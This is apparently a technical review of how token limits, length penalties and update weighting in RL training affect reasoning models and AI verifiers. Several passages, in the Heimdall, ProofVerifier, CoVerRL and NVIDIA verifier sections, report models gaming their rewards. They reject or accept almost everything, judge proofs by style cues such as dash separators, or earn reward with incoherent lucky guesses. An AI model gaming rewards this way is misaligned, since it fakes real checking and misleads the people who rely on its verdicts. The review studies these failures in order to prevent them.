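In an extreme case, Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026, *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*) trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507, a model built to reason at length, with rollouts of only 1,024 tokens. They trained four versions to compare ways of limiting the size of each update. By the end of training, three of the four earned average rewards of about 0.5 on the training problems. But when tested with 16,384 tokens, all four scored below the original model on each of five mathematics benchmarks.

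Reward can therefore rise under a short limit while the model's ability at longer lengths falls. The experiment cannot prove that the limit caused the loss, because it did not include a run of the same model with longer rollouts. A different model in the study, Qwen3-8B-Base, trained with 16,384-token rollouts and was still above its starting level after 30 iterations under one of the two update rules. It collapsed under the other, so a long limit does not prevent instability from other causes.

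### A sweep without a steady trend

The results so far would suggest setting the limit as high as the budget allows. The widest sweep does not support such a simple rule. Researchers at Beihang University, Alibaba, ByteDance and many other institutions ran it for a survey and practical guide, *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). They trained a model on programming problems under six limits, with 16 rollouts per problem, and tested it on LiveCodeBench:

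| Limit | Best step | pass@1 | pass@5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1K | 240 | 0.307 | 0.360 | 0.053 |
| 2K | 380 | 0.330 | 0.398 | 0.068 |
| 4K | 280 | 0.318 | 0.356 | 0.038 |
| 8K | 300 | 0.311 | 0.334 | 0.023 |
| 16K | 340 | 0.336 | 0.362 | 0.026 |
| 30K | 240 | 0.322 | 0.362 | 0.040 |

The 16K limit gives the best accuracy for a single answer, but the 2K limit is nearly as accurate and has the best pass@5 by a wide margin, so it is more promising for best-of-N selection among five answers.

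The researchers suggest that short limits encourage a model to explore a wider range of compact solutions. Li, Huang and colleagues found instead that diversity rose with the limit, but they measured it by counting repeated phrases. Responses can differ in wording and still fail on the same problems, so the two findings are compatible. For 8K, the guide suggests that the model is in a difficult transition, with extra room it cannot yet use well. This explanation was offered after the result was known, and no separate experiment tests it.

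Along with the limit, the team changed how it distributed the model across GPUs and used more machines, so that longer responses would fit into memory. According to the guide, such infrastructure differences can greatly affect results. The number of training steps also varies, from 240 to 380, because each row shows the best checkpoint of its run. Choosing checkpoints by benchmark score makes every figure somewhat too high, and more so for runs whose scores fluctuated.

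Other runs in the guide give a rough idea of the noise. With the limit fixed at 4K, pass@1 stayed between 0.315 and 0.319 and pass@5 between 0.351 and 0.368 as the number of rollouts per problem ranged from 4 to 64. Scores varied much more across limits, so that variation is probably not all noise. But changing the formula that compares rollouts with one another, also at 4K, moved pass@5 from 0.328 to 0.389, about as much as any change of limit did.

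The most important missing detail is response length. If the model rarely wrote more than 4,000 tokens, the runs at 8K, 16K and 30K were nearly the same experiment, and the differences between them reflect infrastructure and chance. If it regularly reached the limit, the dip at 8K needs some other explanation. Until someone repeats the sweep and reports response lengths, little evidence supports the guide's advice to avoid 8K.

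### Raising the limit in stages

Developers of large models often raise the limit step by step during training. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company MiniMax did this for a model with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active for each token. Most of the model's layers use a form of attention whose compute grows almost in proportion to the length of the text, so long rollouts take less compute than in a standard model. MiniMax first trained it with a limit of 40K tokens, then raised the limit to 48K, 56K, 64K, 72K and 80K.

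MiniMax used several indicators to decide when to move to the next stage, and it names two of them. It waited for the perplexity of the generated text, which is low when the model assigns a high probability to each token it produces, to settle. It also looked for the 99th percentile of response length, which only one response in a hundred exceeds, to approach the current limit.

This rule raises the limit while it still affects only a small share of responses, but in the experiments on lasting damage, the early limit was tight enough to hold back response length. The unstable runs in Khatri and colleagues' study had truncation rates of 10 to 15%, so raising the limit at a rate of around 1% leaves a wide margin. MiniMax's success with stages is therefore consistent with the finding that short early limits do lasting harm, especially as its first stage already allowed 40K tokens.

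Even so, late in each stage, the final parts of long responses turned into garbled text, and perplexity rose at the same time. MiniMax traced this to wrong responses, which grew in length much faster than correct ones and reached the limit first. A model usually stops once it arrives at a convincing answer, but when it fails to find one, it may keep trying new approaches or repeat itself. An unfinished response also normally counts as wrong, so nearly all responses at the limit are wrong.

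An invented example shows how this distorts the update. Suppose 8 of 16 rollouts are correct and average 25,000 tokens, while the other 8 are wrong and run to a limit of 48,000. GRPO then gives each token a weight of +1 in a correct rollout and −1 in a wrong one. If every token counts equally, the correct rollouts contribute 200,000 tokens and the wrong ones 384,000, so the total negative weight is almost twice the positive weight, even though half of the rollouts are correct.

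The imbalance is worst near the end of the window. If no correct rollout is longer than 40,000 tokens, every update to the last 8,000 positions makes the sampled tokens less likely, and nothing in the group indicates which tokens should replace them. Enough of these updates could plausibly push the model towards unlikely tokens and produce the garbled endings that MiniMax saw. Raising the limit then allows wrong responses to run even longer.

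MiniMax made three changes to deal with this. It stopped any response once 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99, a sign that the model was repeating itself. It also changed the averaging so that long responses no longer dominated the update. In the example, giving each rollout the same total weight would make the upward and downward pushes equal, but the last 8,000 positions would still receive only downward pushes. The third change reduced the maximum size of updates.

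MiniMax released both the model from the end of the 40K stage and the final 80K model, and it reports their scores side by side:

| Benchmark | Content | 40K | 80K |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 83.3 | 86.0 |
| AIME 2025 | competition mathematics | 74.6 | 76.9 |
| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 62.3 | 65.0 |
| ZebraLogic | logic puzzles | 80.1 | 86.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | repairs to real software | 55.6 | 56.0 |
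| OpenAI-MRCR (128k) | finding passages in long texts | 76.1 | 73.4 |
| TAU-bench (retail) | customer service with tools | 67.8 | 63.5 |

The gains were largest on puzzles, mathematics and programming, where long chains of reasoning are most useful. Scores on two of the other tasks fell. However, the models differed in much more than the training limit. The 80K model trained for longer, and for the later stages MiniMax removed easy problems, added harder ones in mathematics and programming, and cut back on synthetic puzzles, which had led to repetitive responses. Each model also had its own limit at test time. The comparison therefore cannot isolate the effect of longer rollouts from the rest of the second phase of training.

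MiniMax also did not train a model with an 80,000-token limit from the start, so there is no direct evidence that raising the limit in stages works better than using a single long limit. The argument for stages is that they use less compute and make training more stable. In competitive programming, Zhang, Guo and colleagues have since trained with limits of up to 120,000 tokens.

### Length penalties for models that judge

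All of these experiments trained models to solve problems. There is less evidence on models that judge, and the most detailed comes from *StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026). Its models answer a question about a given input by assigning a probability to each of several options. Developers use such models to check, for example, whether a tool call is valid or whether an agent has finished its task.

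The models first answer without reasoning. If no option has a probability of at least 0.9, the model reasons for up to 4,096 tokens and answers again, and the final answer gives the second set of probabilities a weight of 75% and the first 25%. In the RL experiments, this hard limit stayed at 4,096 tokens. Zhuang and colleagues varied a softer budget, B, above which each token reduced the reward:

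reward = S(after) − S(before) − 0.0001 × max(0, length − B)

S scores the model's probabilities against the correct answer, before and after reasoning. It is highest when the model puts all the probability on the correct option, and it penalizes confident errors more heavily.

The penalty can outweigh the benefit of reasoning, even though it seems small. For a question with two options and a budget of 512 tokens, short reasoning that leaves the correct option at 70% gives an S of about 0.24 under Zhuang and colleagues' scoring rule. Reasoning that makes the model certain of the correct option gives an S of 0.35, but if it takes 2,100 tokens, a penalty of 0.16 reduces this to 0.19. The starting score is the same in both cases, so training favours the short and less certain answer.

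Zhuang and colleagues tested the models on held-out questions like those used in training and on DecisionPivot, a set of computational problems. DecisionPivot presents cases in pairs that differ in one detail that changes the answer, such as a number in a request to export data. A model earns credit only if it judges both cases correctly. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters, with length and completion measured on the held-out questions:

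| Training | Held-out accuracy | Pair accuracy | Average reasoning tokens | Finished within 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 74.4% | 60.4% | 1,140 | 89.5% |
| B = 512 | 74.6% | 52.9% | 511 | 99.7% |
| B = 2,048 | 74.3% | 59.2% | 677 | 99.3% |
| B = 3,072 | 74.8% | 59.9% | 722 | 99.3% |
| No penalty | 74.5% | 61.7% | 1,186 | 91.6% |

The budget made almost no difference to accuracy on the held-out questions, so the model didn't need most of its reasoning there. On DecisionPivot, the model wrote about 2,100 tokens on average before RL, and a 512-token budget halved that length and lowered pair accuracy by 7.5 percentage points. Accuracy also fell, to 53.8%, in a second 512-token run with a different scoring rule, which suggests that the budget caused the drop.

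The losses came from the cases with longer computations. Zhuang and colleagues grouped the DecisionPivot cases by how many tokens the model had written before RL. With a budget of 2,048 tokens, accuracy rose by 2.5 points on cases that had taken fewer than 512 tokens and fell by 5.9 points on cases that had taken 2,048 to 4,095. With a budget of 3,072, accuracy on the longer cases fell by 4.2 points.

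Removing the penalty gave the highest pair accuracy, 61.7%, only slightly above the 60.4% from before RL. Without the penalty, about a third of the reasoning on DecisionPivot reached the 4,096-token limit unfinished, compared with about a tenth under the 3,072-token budget. A model that writes solutions would lose many answers this way, but here the software closes the reasoning and reads the probabilities anyway, so an unfinished check still gives a verdict. With so many checks unfinished, a higher hard limit might have improved accuracy further, but Zhuang and colleagues kept it fixed.

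The model with 9 billion parameters, by contrast, often fell into repetition before RL and finished only 45.9% of its reasoning on the held-out questions. Training with a budget of 3,072 tokens raised this to 93.9%, cut the average length from 2,494 to 868 tokens and increased pair accuracy from 53.3% to 59.9%. Pair accuracy was slightly higher, at 61.1%, with a budget of 2,048 tokens. The gains came from cases where the model had previously failed to stop, but accuracy still fell on long computations that it used to complete.

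The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, used only about 300 tokens on average, far below any of the budgets. RL with a budget of 3,072 tokens barely changed its pair accuracy, which went from 87.2% to 86.9%. These differences have more to do with how each model reasoned before RL than with its size, since the 9B model most often failed to stop.

The length at which a penalty begins therefore matters more than whether a penalty is used. Khatri and colleagues also tried replacing the inserted sentence in ScaleRL with a length penalty. It applied only to correct responses, began at 12,000 tokens and grew to a full point at 14,000. The fitted asymptote stayed within the error margin. That penalty affected only responses close to the limit, whereas the 512-token budget began at about a quarter of the 4B model's previous average length on DecisionPivot.

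## What happens to length and accuracy within a training run

Comparing two generation limits takes at least two training runs, but a single run also provides evidence about whether longer reasoning improves accuracy. Researchers save copies of the model during RL, called checkpoints, and measure the accuracy and average response length of each. Both often rise together, as they did for the DeepSeek model. This pattern suggests that longer reasoning made the model more accurate, but it cannot prove it, because the model also learns other things between checkpoints.

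### Heimdall's early jump

*Heimdall* describes a verifier that Wenlei Shi and Xing Jin of ByteDance trained on competition mathematics. The verifier ends each verdict with 1 if it judges the solution's final answer correct and 0 if not. The reward is +1 for a right verdict and -1 for a wrong one, regardless of the reasoning or its length.

To make the training data, Shi and Jin sampled 16 solutions per problem from an open reasoning model, compared each final answer with the known one, and removed every problem whose solutions were all correct or all wrong. If all 16 solutions to a very hard problem are wrong, a verifier can earn full reward by recognising that the problem is hard and rejecting every solution. When a problem has both right and wrong solutions, its difficulty doesn't reveal which are right, so the verifier has to read them. A comparison run without this filter fell further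 behind as training went on.

With the filter, Heimdall's accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 problems rose from 62.5% to 94.5%. Much of the gain came before response length began to climb steadily, though Shi and Jin present it as accuracy growing with length. Heimdall overtook OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9% on the same test, in fewer than 20 training steps, so at least 18 of the 32 percentage points came while length was still fluctuating. Later, length grew constantly while accuracy levelled off.

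Shi and Jin suggest that a small adjustment was enough to produce the early gain and that the hardest cases needed more and more tokens. This is plausible, but they had no run that limited length in the later phase, so the extra tokens may not have been necessary. They also measured length on the training problems but accuracy on AIME. The 94.5% is probably slightly too high, because they chose the final checkpoint by its AIME 2024 score, and accuracy on AIME 2025 was lower.

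### A log-linear trend in competitive programming

Zhang, Guo and colleagues found a more regular relationship in their study of competitive programming. They fine-tuned a model with 36 billion parameters on about 6,000 worked examples, then trained it with RL on about 10,000 problems. Each step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each. They tested successive checkpoints on AetherCode, a set of 456 problems from contests such as the International Olympiad in Informatics. Accuracy followed a straight line when they plotted it against the logarithm of average length:

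accuracy ≈ α + β × log₂(average number of tokens)

Here β is the gain from each doubling of length. If going from 20,000 to 40,000 tokens adds six percentage points, gaining another six requires going to 80,000. Compute grows even faster than length because the model's attention mechanism compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length roughly quadruples that part of the work. At an average of about 100,000 tokens, a single training step took around four hours on 256 A100 GPUs. This is why Zhang, Guo and colleagues turned to pipelines that spread reasoning over several shorter responses.

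They describe the line as a regularity of their own setup and use it mainly to compare training recipes. A team can fit it to early checkpoints and see whether a change raises the whole line or makes it steeper. But each point on the line is a different checkpoint, so the slope does not predict how accuracy would change if a single checkpoint wrote more.

### Learning to judge before learning to solve

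Training the model as a verifier first was one change that raised the line. Zhang, Guo and colleagues collected about 160,000 programs from earlier runs and labelled them by running the tests. The model reasoned about each program, tracing its execution and looking for inputs that would break it, and earned a point for a correct verdict. This training raised precision from about 0.78 to 0.89, as noted earlier. The researchers report the average verdict length only for the trained model, so it is unclear whether longer verdicts caused the rise.

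The team then trained the same model to write programs. Under the 90,000-token limit, a model without the verification stage levelled off at an accuracy of about 0.33, when its responses averaged around 70,000 tokens. The model that had first learned to verify reached about 0.38 at a similar length, so average length alone does not determine accuracy.

Verification training improved the model's programs before it received any RL for writing them. Accuracy with one attempt rose from about 20% to 26%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the model solved between 57% and 59% of problems both before and after verification training. This stage seems to have made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, without enabling it to solve new ones. After RL on writing programs, the share solved in 256 attempts rose to about 73%.

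Zhang, Guo and colleagues suggest that the model learned to check its own work as it wrote. Or it may have picked up useful algorithms from the programs it judged, many of which were correct. The verifier-trained model also had more training in total, but the other model had stopped improving, so more of the same training would probably not have closed the gap.

Two other projects combine the tasks in a similar way. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes training on verification before generation, and also alternating between the two. In *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026), a verification phase starts when the model's progress in generation stalls. The LongCat team found that this sped up training and improved generation.

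Zhang, Guo and colleagues then continued the verifier-trained run with a limit of 120,000 tokens, and accuracy kept rising along the same line. They report no matching run that continued for as long at 90,000, so some of the gain may have come from further training. The final checkpoint averaged more than 100,000 tokens per response, so the higher limit was certainly necessary for the extra length. The model without verification training had levelled off at 90,000, which suggests that the extra accuracy also required the higher limit, but this is less certain because that model had a different starting point.

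### Replacing a fixed limit with a random one

The second change made the line steeper. The fixed limit of 90,000 tokens doesn't reward brevity below the limit, but a correct program that crosses it loses its whole reward. Zhang, Guo and colleagues smoothed this sudden drop with randomized clipping, which draws the limit L at random.

A response with a given length earns its score only if the random limit turns out to be at least that long. Its average reward is therefore

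average reward = score × P(L ≥ length)

If every limit between a and b is equally likely, the probability for a length between a and b is the share of that range that lies above it:

P(L ≥ length) = (b − length) / (b − a)

The team set a to 60,000 and b to 90,000. A correct response of 75,000 tokens has an average reward of (90,000 − 75,000) / (90,000 − 60,000) = 0.5. At 66,000 tokens the average is 0.8, and at 87,000 it is 0.1. Correct responses of up to 60,000 tokens always earn full reward. Wrong responses earn zero at any length, so the penalty does not discourage the model from exploring longer when it has not found a solution.

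Randomized clipping was more efficient, giving higher accuracy at the same average length. But a steeper rise in accuracy with length does not necessarily mean a better final model. Suppose one run goes from an accuracy of 0.20 at 20,000 tokens to 0.33 at 70,000, and another starts at the same point but reaches 0.33 at 55,000. The gain per doubling of length is 7.2 percentage points in the first run and 8.9 in the second, though both models end up equally accurate. A length penalty can produce a steeper rise just by removing unnecessary tokens.

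### Other reasons for length to change

Comparing models after the same number of training steps, but under different length penalties, gives better evidence than following one model over time. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* does this with three small models. Accuracy usually rose with average length up to a point, then flattened or fell. On AIME 2024, the best version of Qwen3-4B-Base scored 24.7% with about 6,600 tokens per response, while the version without a penalty scored 19.5% with more than 12,000. That gap is only about one and a half of the competition's 30 problems, but similar peaks appeared on other mathematics and programming tests. Qwen3-1.7B was a partial exception, because its version without a penalty did as well as the best penalised one, or slightly better.

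Longer reasoning made the models' answers more scattered, but the most common answer among many samples kept improving with length, even where single answers got worse. For example, on a hypothetical set of ten problems, a model with short responses solves six every time and never solves the other four, so a single answer and a vote are both right 60% of the time. A model with long responses solves eight of the problems 65% of the time and never solves the other two. A single answer is then right only 52% of the time, but a vote over many samples is right on 80% of the problems. If the tests used the training limit of about 16,000 tokens, unfinished responses could account for some of the scatter.

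Differences in length can also distort comparisons between training methods. In *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), models trained with a new token-credit method wrote 3,275 tokens on average, and those trained with GRPO wrote 1,208. The largest gains over GRPO came in the two cases where the GRPO model's responses had become unusually short, at 652 and 831 tokens under a limit of 10,240. The researchers say that separating the effects of the method and length would require a GRPO baseline with equally long responses or more training.

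Length can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), a study of RL with language models as graders, responses grew from about 1,900 to 4,900 tokens on legal questions and from about 2,400 to 4,900 on financial questions. This happened with every grader the researchers tried on those questions, so the growth is not evidence that a particular grader was good. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), the median response from Qwen3 8B and GLM4 9B instead became shorter during RL, whether or not the researchers added errors to the rewards.

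The extra text in a long response does not necessarily help the model reach its answer. *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) compares two rewards on a puzzle about finding the longest increasing sequence in a list of numbers. Responses quickly became short when only the answer was rewarded. Adding a reward for format kept them about as long as before training, and the share containing Python code rose from 35% to nearly all. But the model did not work through the code to reach its answer, and final accuracy was similar under both rewards.

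### Token weights that shorten or lengthen verdicts

Sometimes the change in length comes from the arithmetic of the update. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ProofVerifier*, trained models to judge mathematical proofs written in prose. Only the verdict earns reward. How strongly an update pushes each token of a response up or down depends on a weight w. For a group of G responses, the two usual choices are

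GRPO-like: w = 1 / (G × length of this response)

DAPO-like: w = 1 / (combined length of all G responses)

Under the GRPO-like rule, every response has the same total weight, so each token of a short response counts for more. Under the DAPO-like rule, every token has the same weight, so a long response has more influence in total. Yang and colleagues mixed the two, with 60% of the first and 40% of the second:

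balanced: w = 0.6 × w(GRPO-like) + 0.4 × w(DAPO-like)

Take two responses that both correctly accept a valid proof. One does so after 500 tokens without much checking, and the other examines every step in 5,000 tokens. With only these two responses counted, the weights are:

| Rule | Per token, 500-token response | Per token, 5,000-token response | Total, 500-token response | Total, 5,000-token response |
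|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO-like | 0.00100 | 0.00010 | 50% | 50% |
| DAPO-like | 0.00018 | 0.00018 | 9% | 91% |
| Balanced | 0.00067 | 0.00013 | 34% | 66% |

Both responses earn the same reward, but the GRPO-like rule reinforces each token of the superficial one ten times as strongly. Early in training, the models accepted too many proofs, and their acceptances were much shorter than their rejections, which had to locate an error. The rule reinforced these short acceptances until the models wrote almost no reasoning.

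The same rule also penalizes short acceptances of flawed proofs more strongly per token, which should counteract the drift. The training data may explain why it did not. Of the 20,904 proofs, 13,901 are correct, so a model that accepts everything is right 66% of the time. A model that rejects only the 1,489 refusals and empty arguments, which are easy to spot, is right 74% of the time without checking any mathematics. This fits the observation that reward still looked good after the reasoning had collapsed.

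The DAPO-like rule led to the opposite failure, in which responses kept getting longer and were often repetitive. In the MiniMax run, the longest responses were mostly wrong, so giving every token equal weight produced a surplus of negative updates. When a verifier judges proofs, its long responses are often the ones in which it finds a real flaw and earns a reward. Equal weight per token then gives these responses, including any padding, most of the influence on training.

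With balanced weights, length stayed between these extremes for more than 300 training steps. The 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on human-labelled proofs rose from 71.6% to 76.8%, and the two larger models also improved. The team compared the three rules by reward and response length, so it is unclear how much of the accuracy gain came from the weighting. The team chose the 60% share empirically, and it may not suit other tasks.

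ProofVerifier's training algorithm, GSPO, may have made the collapse worse. GSPO is a relative of GRPO that adjusts updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. According to *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026), the bias towards short responses has more effect in GSPO because correct responses dominate its updates, while in GRPO the effects of correct and wrong responses roughly balance. The GRPO-like rule can also lengthen responses, because spreading a penalty over more tokens weakens it for each one. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that training on both correct and wrong responses produced longer outputs, and attributed the growth mainly to the wrong ones. The effect on average length therefore depends on how often the model is right.

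Yang and colleagues also had to guard against incoherent responses, which can earn reward through a lucky guess. Before several training runs collapsed, they saw repeated phrases, loops and abrupt conclusions in responses that still sometimes earned reward. They added a second language model that checked only whether the text was coherent and cancelled the reward if it was not. In one stretch of training, this model flagged between 0.6% and 2.0% of responses. Without such a filter, the models being trained usually deteriorated badly within 5 to 10 steps of the first signs of incoherence.

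### Verdicts without reasoning

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a verifier stops reasoning. One model solves problems and judges its own solutions, with no known answers to train on. The model's most common answer to a problem serves as a provisional label for training it as a verifier, and the verifier in turn filters out problems where that answer looks wrong.

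The team trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with and without a thinking mode. Without it, verdicts shrank from more than 500 tokens to almost none within 100 steps, until the model wrote little more than whether the answer was correct. Its verification accuracy stayed well below the thinking version's throughout training. This supports the view that a verifier needs some written reasoning, but it does not show how much, since the experiment compared two modes rather than several lengths. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* reports a similar collapse in a model that answered health questions, whose responses fell from 808 tokens to about one between steps 9 and 49. That model's final score was lower than its starting score.

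A verifier can also learn to give almost every solution the same verdict. When Pan and colleagues combined majority-vote labels with an earlier method for training a model to verify and revise, the verifier came to reject nearly all solutions, right or wrong. They attribute this to unbalanced training examples, since wrong solutions varied much more than right ones. Their own method used equal numbers of each and avoided the problem, though it also used a different RL algorithm. As with Heimdall's one-sided problems, unbalanced data let the verifier earn reward without checking.

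### Higher precision with fewer tokens

A verifier's scores can also improve while its reasoning gets shorter. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge proofs. They used about 3,000 human-labelled proofs, a generation limit of 16,384 tokens and no length penalty. They rewarded verdicts that matched the labels.

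They tested the model on 204 proofs from recent competitions and on solutions to 19 hard problems with numerical answers. For each of the 19 problems, half the solutions had the right final answer and half did not. The team also trained and tested the model with two different prompts. The standard prompt tolerates small slips, while the strict one demands a rigorous justification for every step. Precision and recall in the table are for the majority of five verdicts:

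| Prompt | Training | Proof precision | Proof recall | Final-answer precision | Final-answer recall | Tokens per proof verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Before RL | 22.9% | 99.96% | 60.4% | 67.4% | 6,327 |
| Standard | After RL | 54.0% | 94.6% | 62.6% | 17.2% | 5,271 |
| Strict | Before RL | 57.6% | 87.1% | 64.9% | 15.5% | 8,503 |
| Strict | After RL | 49.7% | 95.8% | 66.3% | 22.7% | 6,008 |

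With the standard prompt, precision on proofs more than doubled while verdicts became 17% shorter. Precision on final answers rose by only about two points, which is within the variation between repeated tests. Mahdavi and colleagues suggest that the model mainly learned a more suitable threshold for accepting a proof. It may also have learned to recognise features of badly written proofs, such as missing justifications, without getting much better at checking the mathematics.

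The final-answer results support this reading. Since half of the solutions were right, the precision and recall figures imply that the model accepted about 67% of right solutions and 44% of wrong ones before training, and about 17% and 10% afterwards. The trained model accepted roughly a quarter as many solutions from each group and was only slightly better at telling them apart. Some solutions with the right answer may have deserved rejection for faulty reasoning, so the low recall is not necessarily a failure. But a solution with a wrong final answer always contains an error, and more than a third of the solutions the trained model accepted had a wrong final answer.

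Before any RL, the strict prompt gave a proof precision of 57.6%, higher than RL achieved with the standard prompt. RL then lowered precision and raised recall under the strict prompt, bringing the two versions closer together. Here too, training seems to have moved the model towards a common threshold, although this does not rule out some improvement in checking.

Training may have rewarded attention to style. Mahdavi and colleagues wrote a rule for the matching test set that ignored the argument. It rejected every proof whose problem mentioned a triangle, accepted the remaining proofs that used a line of dashes as a separator, and rejected the rest. The rule was right 65% of the time, because language models often fail at geometry and OpenAI's more accurate models tend to separate sections with dashes. A small classifier that used only a numerical summary of the text reached 75%, slightly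 above the Qwen3 model before training. If the training proofs contain the same patterns, a verifier can earn much of its reward from them without reading closely.

Heimdall transferred in the other direction, from final answers to proofs. Shi and Jin had experts review its verdicts on ten olympiad proofs, two of which were correct. Heimdall accepted both and rejected seven of the eight flawed ones. Nine correct verdicts out of ten is encouraging, but rejecting every proof would have given eight, so the test is too small to settle whether training on balanced final answers improves checking.

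Rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict addresses the problem more directly. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had mathematicians mark the errors in proofs written by language models, then used another model to compare each verifier's explanation with the experts' notes. Across 11 models, the average share of invalid proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if its explanation was sound. Many correct verdicts were therefore based on wrong or incomplete reasoning, which a reward for the verdict alone would reinforce.

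Kong and colleagues also trained the same 35-billion-parameter model with each kind of reward. The model rejected 51.6% of invalid proofs before training, 67.3% after training with reward for the verdict alone, and 72.1% after training with reward for the explanation as well. Both trained versions accepted about 66% of valid proofs, down from 76.1%, so the additional gain from rewarding the explanation did not come from rejecting proofs more often in general. But the test contained only 94 proofs, and the difference between the two rewards is fewer than five of them.

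## Giving a finished model more tokens to think

Comparing checkpoints cannot isolate the effect of extra tokens, so researchers also take one finished model and change only how much it writes. The result still depends on how they change the length.

### Ways to change the budget

The simplest method is to change the generation limit and count truncated responses as wrong.

Budget forcing controls the length of a model's reasoning by editing the response as the model generates it. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes its use with s1-32B, a model that learned to reason from only 1,000 examples. Once the reasoning reaches the chosen length, the software inserts the marker that ends it, and the model must answer. If the model would finish earlier, the software replaces the marker with "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. According to *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025),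 some experimenters add "Wait" a fixed number of times, while others keep adding it until the reasoning reaches an exact length.

A developer can also train a model to follow a requested length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, did this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose prompts ended with an instruction to think for a given number of tokens. The reward was

reward = 1[correct] − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

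A correct answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens earns a reward of 0.7, so correctness matters more than length. On mathematics problems, L1's average length was within about 3% of the requested length. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than budget forcing. Some of that lead may come from L1's practice at short lengths, because Aggarwal and Welleck trained it with a limit of about 4,000 tokens and applied budget forcing to a model trained with a limit of 24,000.

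Commercial models usually offer effort settings. *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, from Anthropic, explains that the model receives the setting with the prompt and learned in training how to behave at each level. Other developers use different mechanisms. According to *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026), Qwen3's software interrupts the reasoning, whereas Kimi K3's training penalized responses that exceeded a token budget for each problem. "High" effort therefore means different things in different models, and raising the setting may change how a model works as well as how much it writes.

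### Why forced continuation is a poor test

Adding "Wait" affects only the responses that the model was ready to finish, and those are correct more often than the rest. Suppose a model finishes 70 of 100 problems before reaching the token limit and gets 56 of them right. Forcing it to continue can correct at most 14 wrong answers, but it could change up to 56 right ones to wrong. It doesn't affect the other 30 responses, which had already reached the limit.

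In experiments, forcing a model to continue reasoning often lowers its accuracy. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) tested this on models trained on DeepSeek-R1's responses. As the number of forced restarts grew, average reasoning rose from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens and accuracy fell steadily. The extra text often replaced useful partial work instead of building on it. A model that wrote 25,000 tokens on a hard problem without being forced to might do much better.

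In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B by RL with a 4K-token limit, then forced it to continue up to four times under a 64K-token limit. It wrote about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per response. Accuracy did not change on competition mathematics, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and by 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench.

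Before that training, a 4K-token limit truncated 96% of the model's responses on GPQA Diamond. Making the model answer at the cut-off raised accuracy by 56.2 points on that benchmark, but by only 8.9 points on AIME. The model had usually reasoned enough to answer the science questions but had not yet solved most of the mathematics problems. A low score under a tight limit can therefore mean either that the model had not solved the problem or that it was cut off before giving its answer.

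### The training limit affects later gains

Zavidnyi and colleagues also found that the limit used in training determines how much a model gains from a higher limit later. These are Qwen3.5-4B's scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, without any forcing:

| Limit in the test | Before RL | After RL with an 8K limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2K | 0.0% | 1.1% |
| 4K | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8K | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16K | 34.2% | 56.5% |
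| 32K | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64K | 78.8% | 56.5% |

Testing only at 8K tokens would reveal a 41-point gain from training but not the 22-point loss at 64K. With 64K available, the original model wrote about 27,000 tokens on average and the trained versions about 6,000. The same reversal appeared in all 18 mathematics training runs, which covered three small models.

The training limits in this experiment were severe, since the 8K limit truncated 95% of the original model's AIME responses. Truncation seems to matter more than brevity, because fine-tuning on artificially shortened solutions had the same effect as RL, but fine-tuning on naturally short ones did not. The drop in score also varies by task. At 64K, the 8K-trained model lost only 2.2 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.0 on LiveCodeBench, while writing 59% and 78% fewer tokens, respectively.

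Testing at only one token limit can also favour the wrong training method. *The Art of Efficient Reasoning* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several rewards for brevity at limits from 2K to 32K tokens. The most aggressive length penalty did best at 2K but damaged reasoning at 32K.

### Frontier models with millions of tokens

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied much larger budgets in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt. That total counts everything the model read and wrote over many calls. Each call could use at most 16,000 reasoning tokens, so the study measures persistence over a long attempt more than the length of one chain of thought. When the text in the model's context passed 130,000 tokens, the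 model summarized the earlier part and continued. It could submit up to 999 answers per attempt, and in half of the attempts it received feedback on whether each one was correct.

To build a curve, the team recorded the best score s that each attempt reached and the number of tokens κ used by then:

S(t) = s if κ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise

The curve is the average of S(t) over all attempts. If three of five attempts succeed, after 0.4, 2 and 6 million tokens, the curve is at 20% at 1 million tokens and 60% at 10 million. It cannot fall, because a later wrong submission does not cancel an earlier correct one. Scoring only the first submission or only the last gave lower results on most benchmarks.

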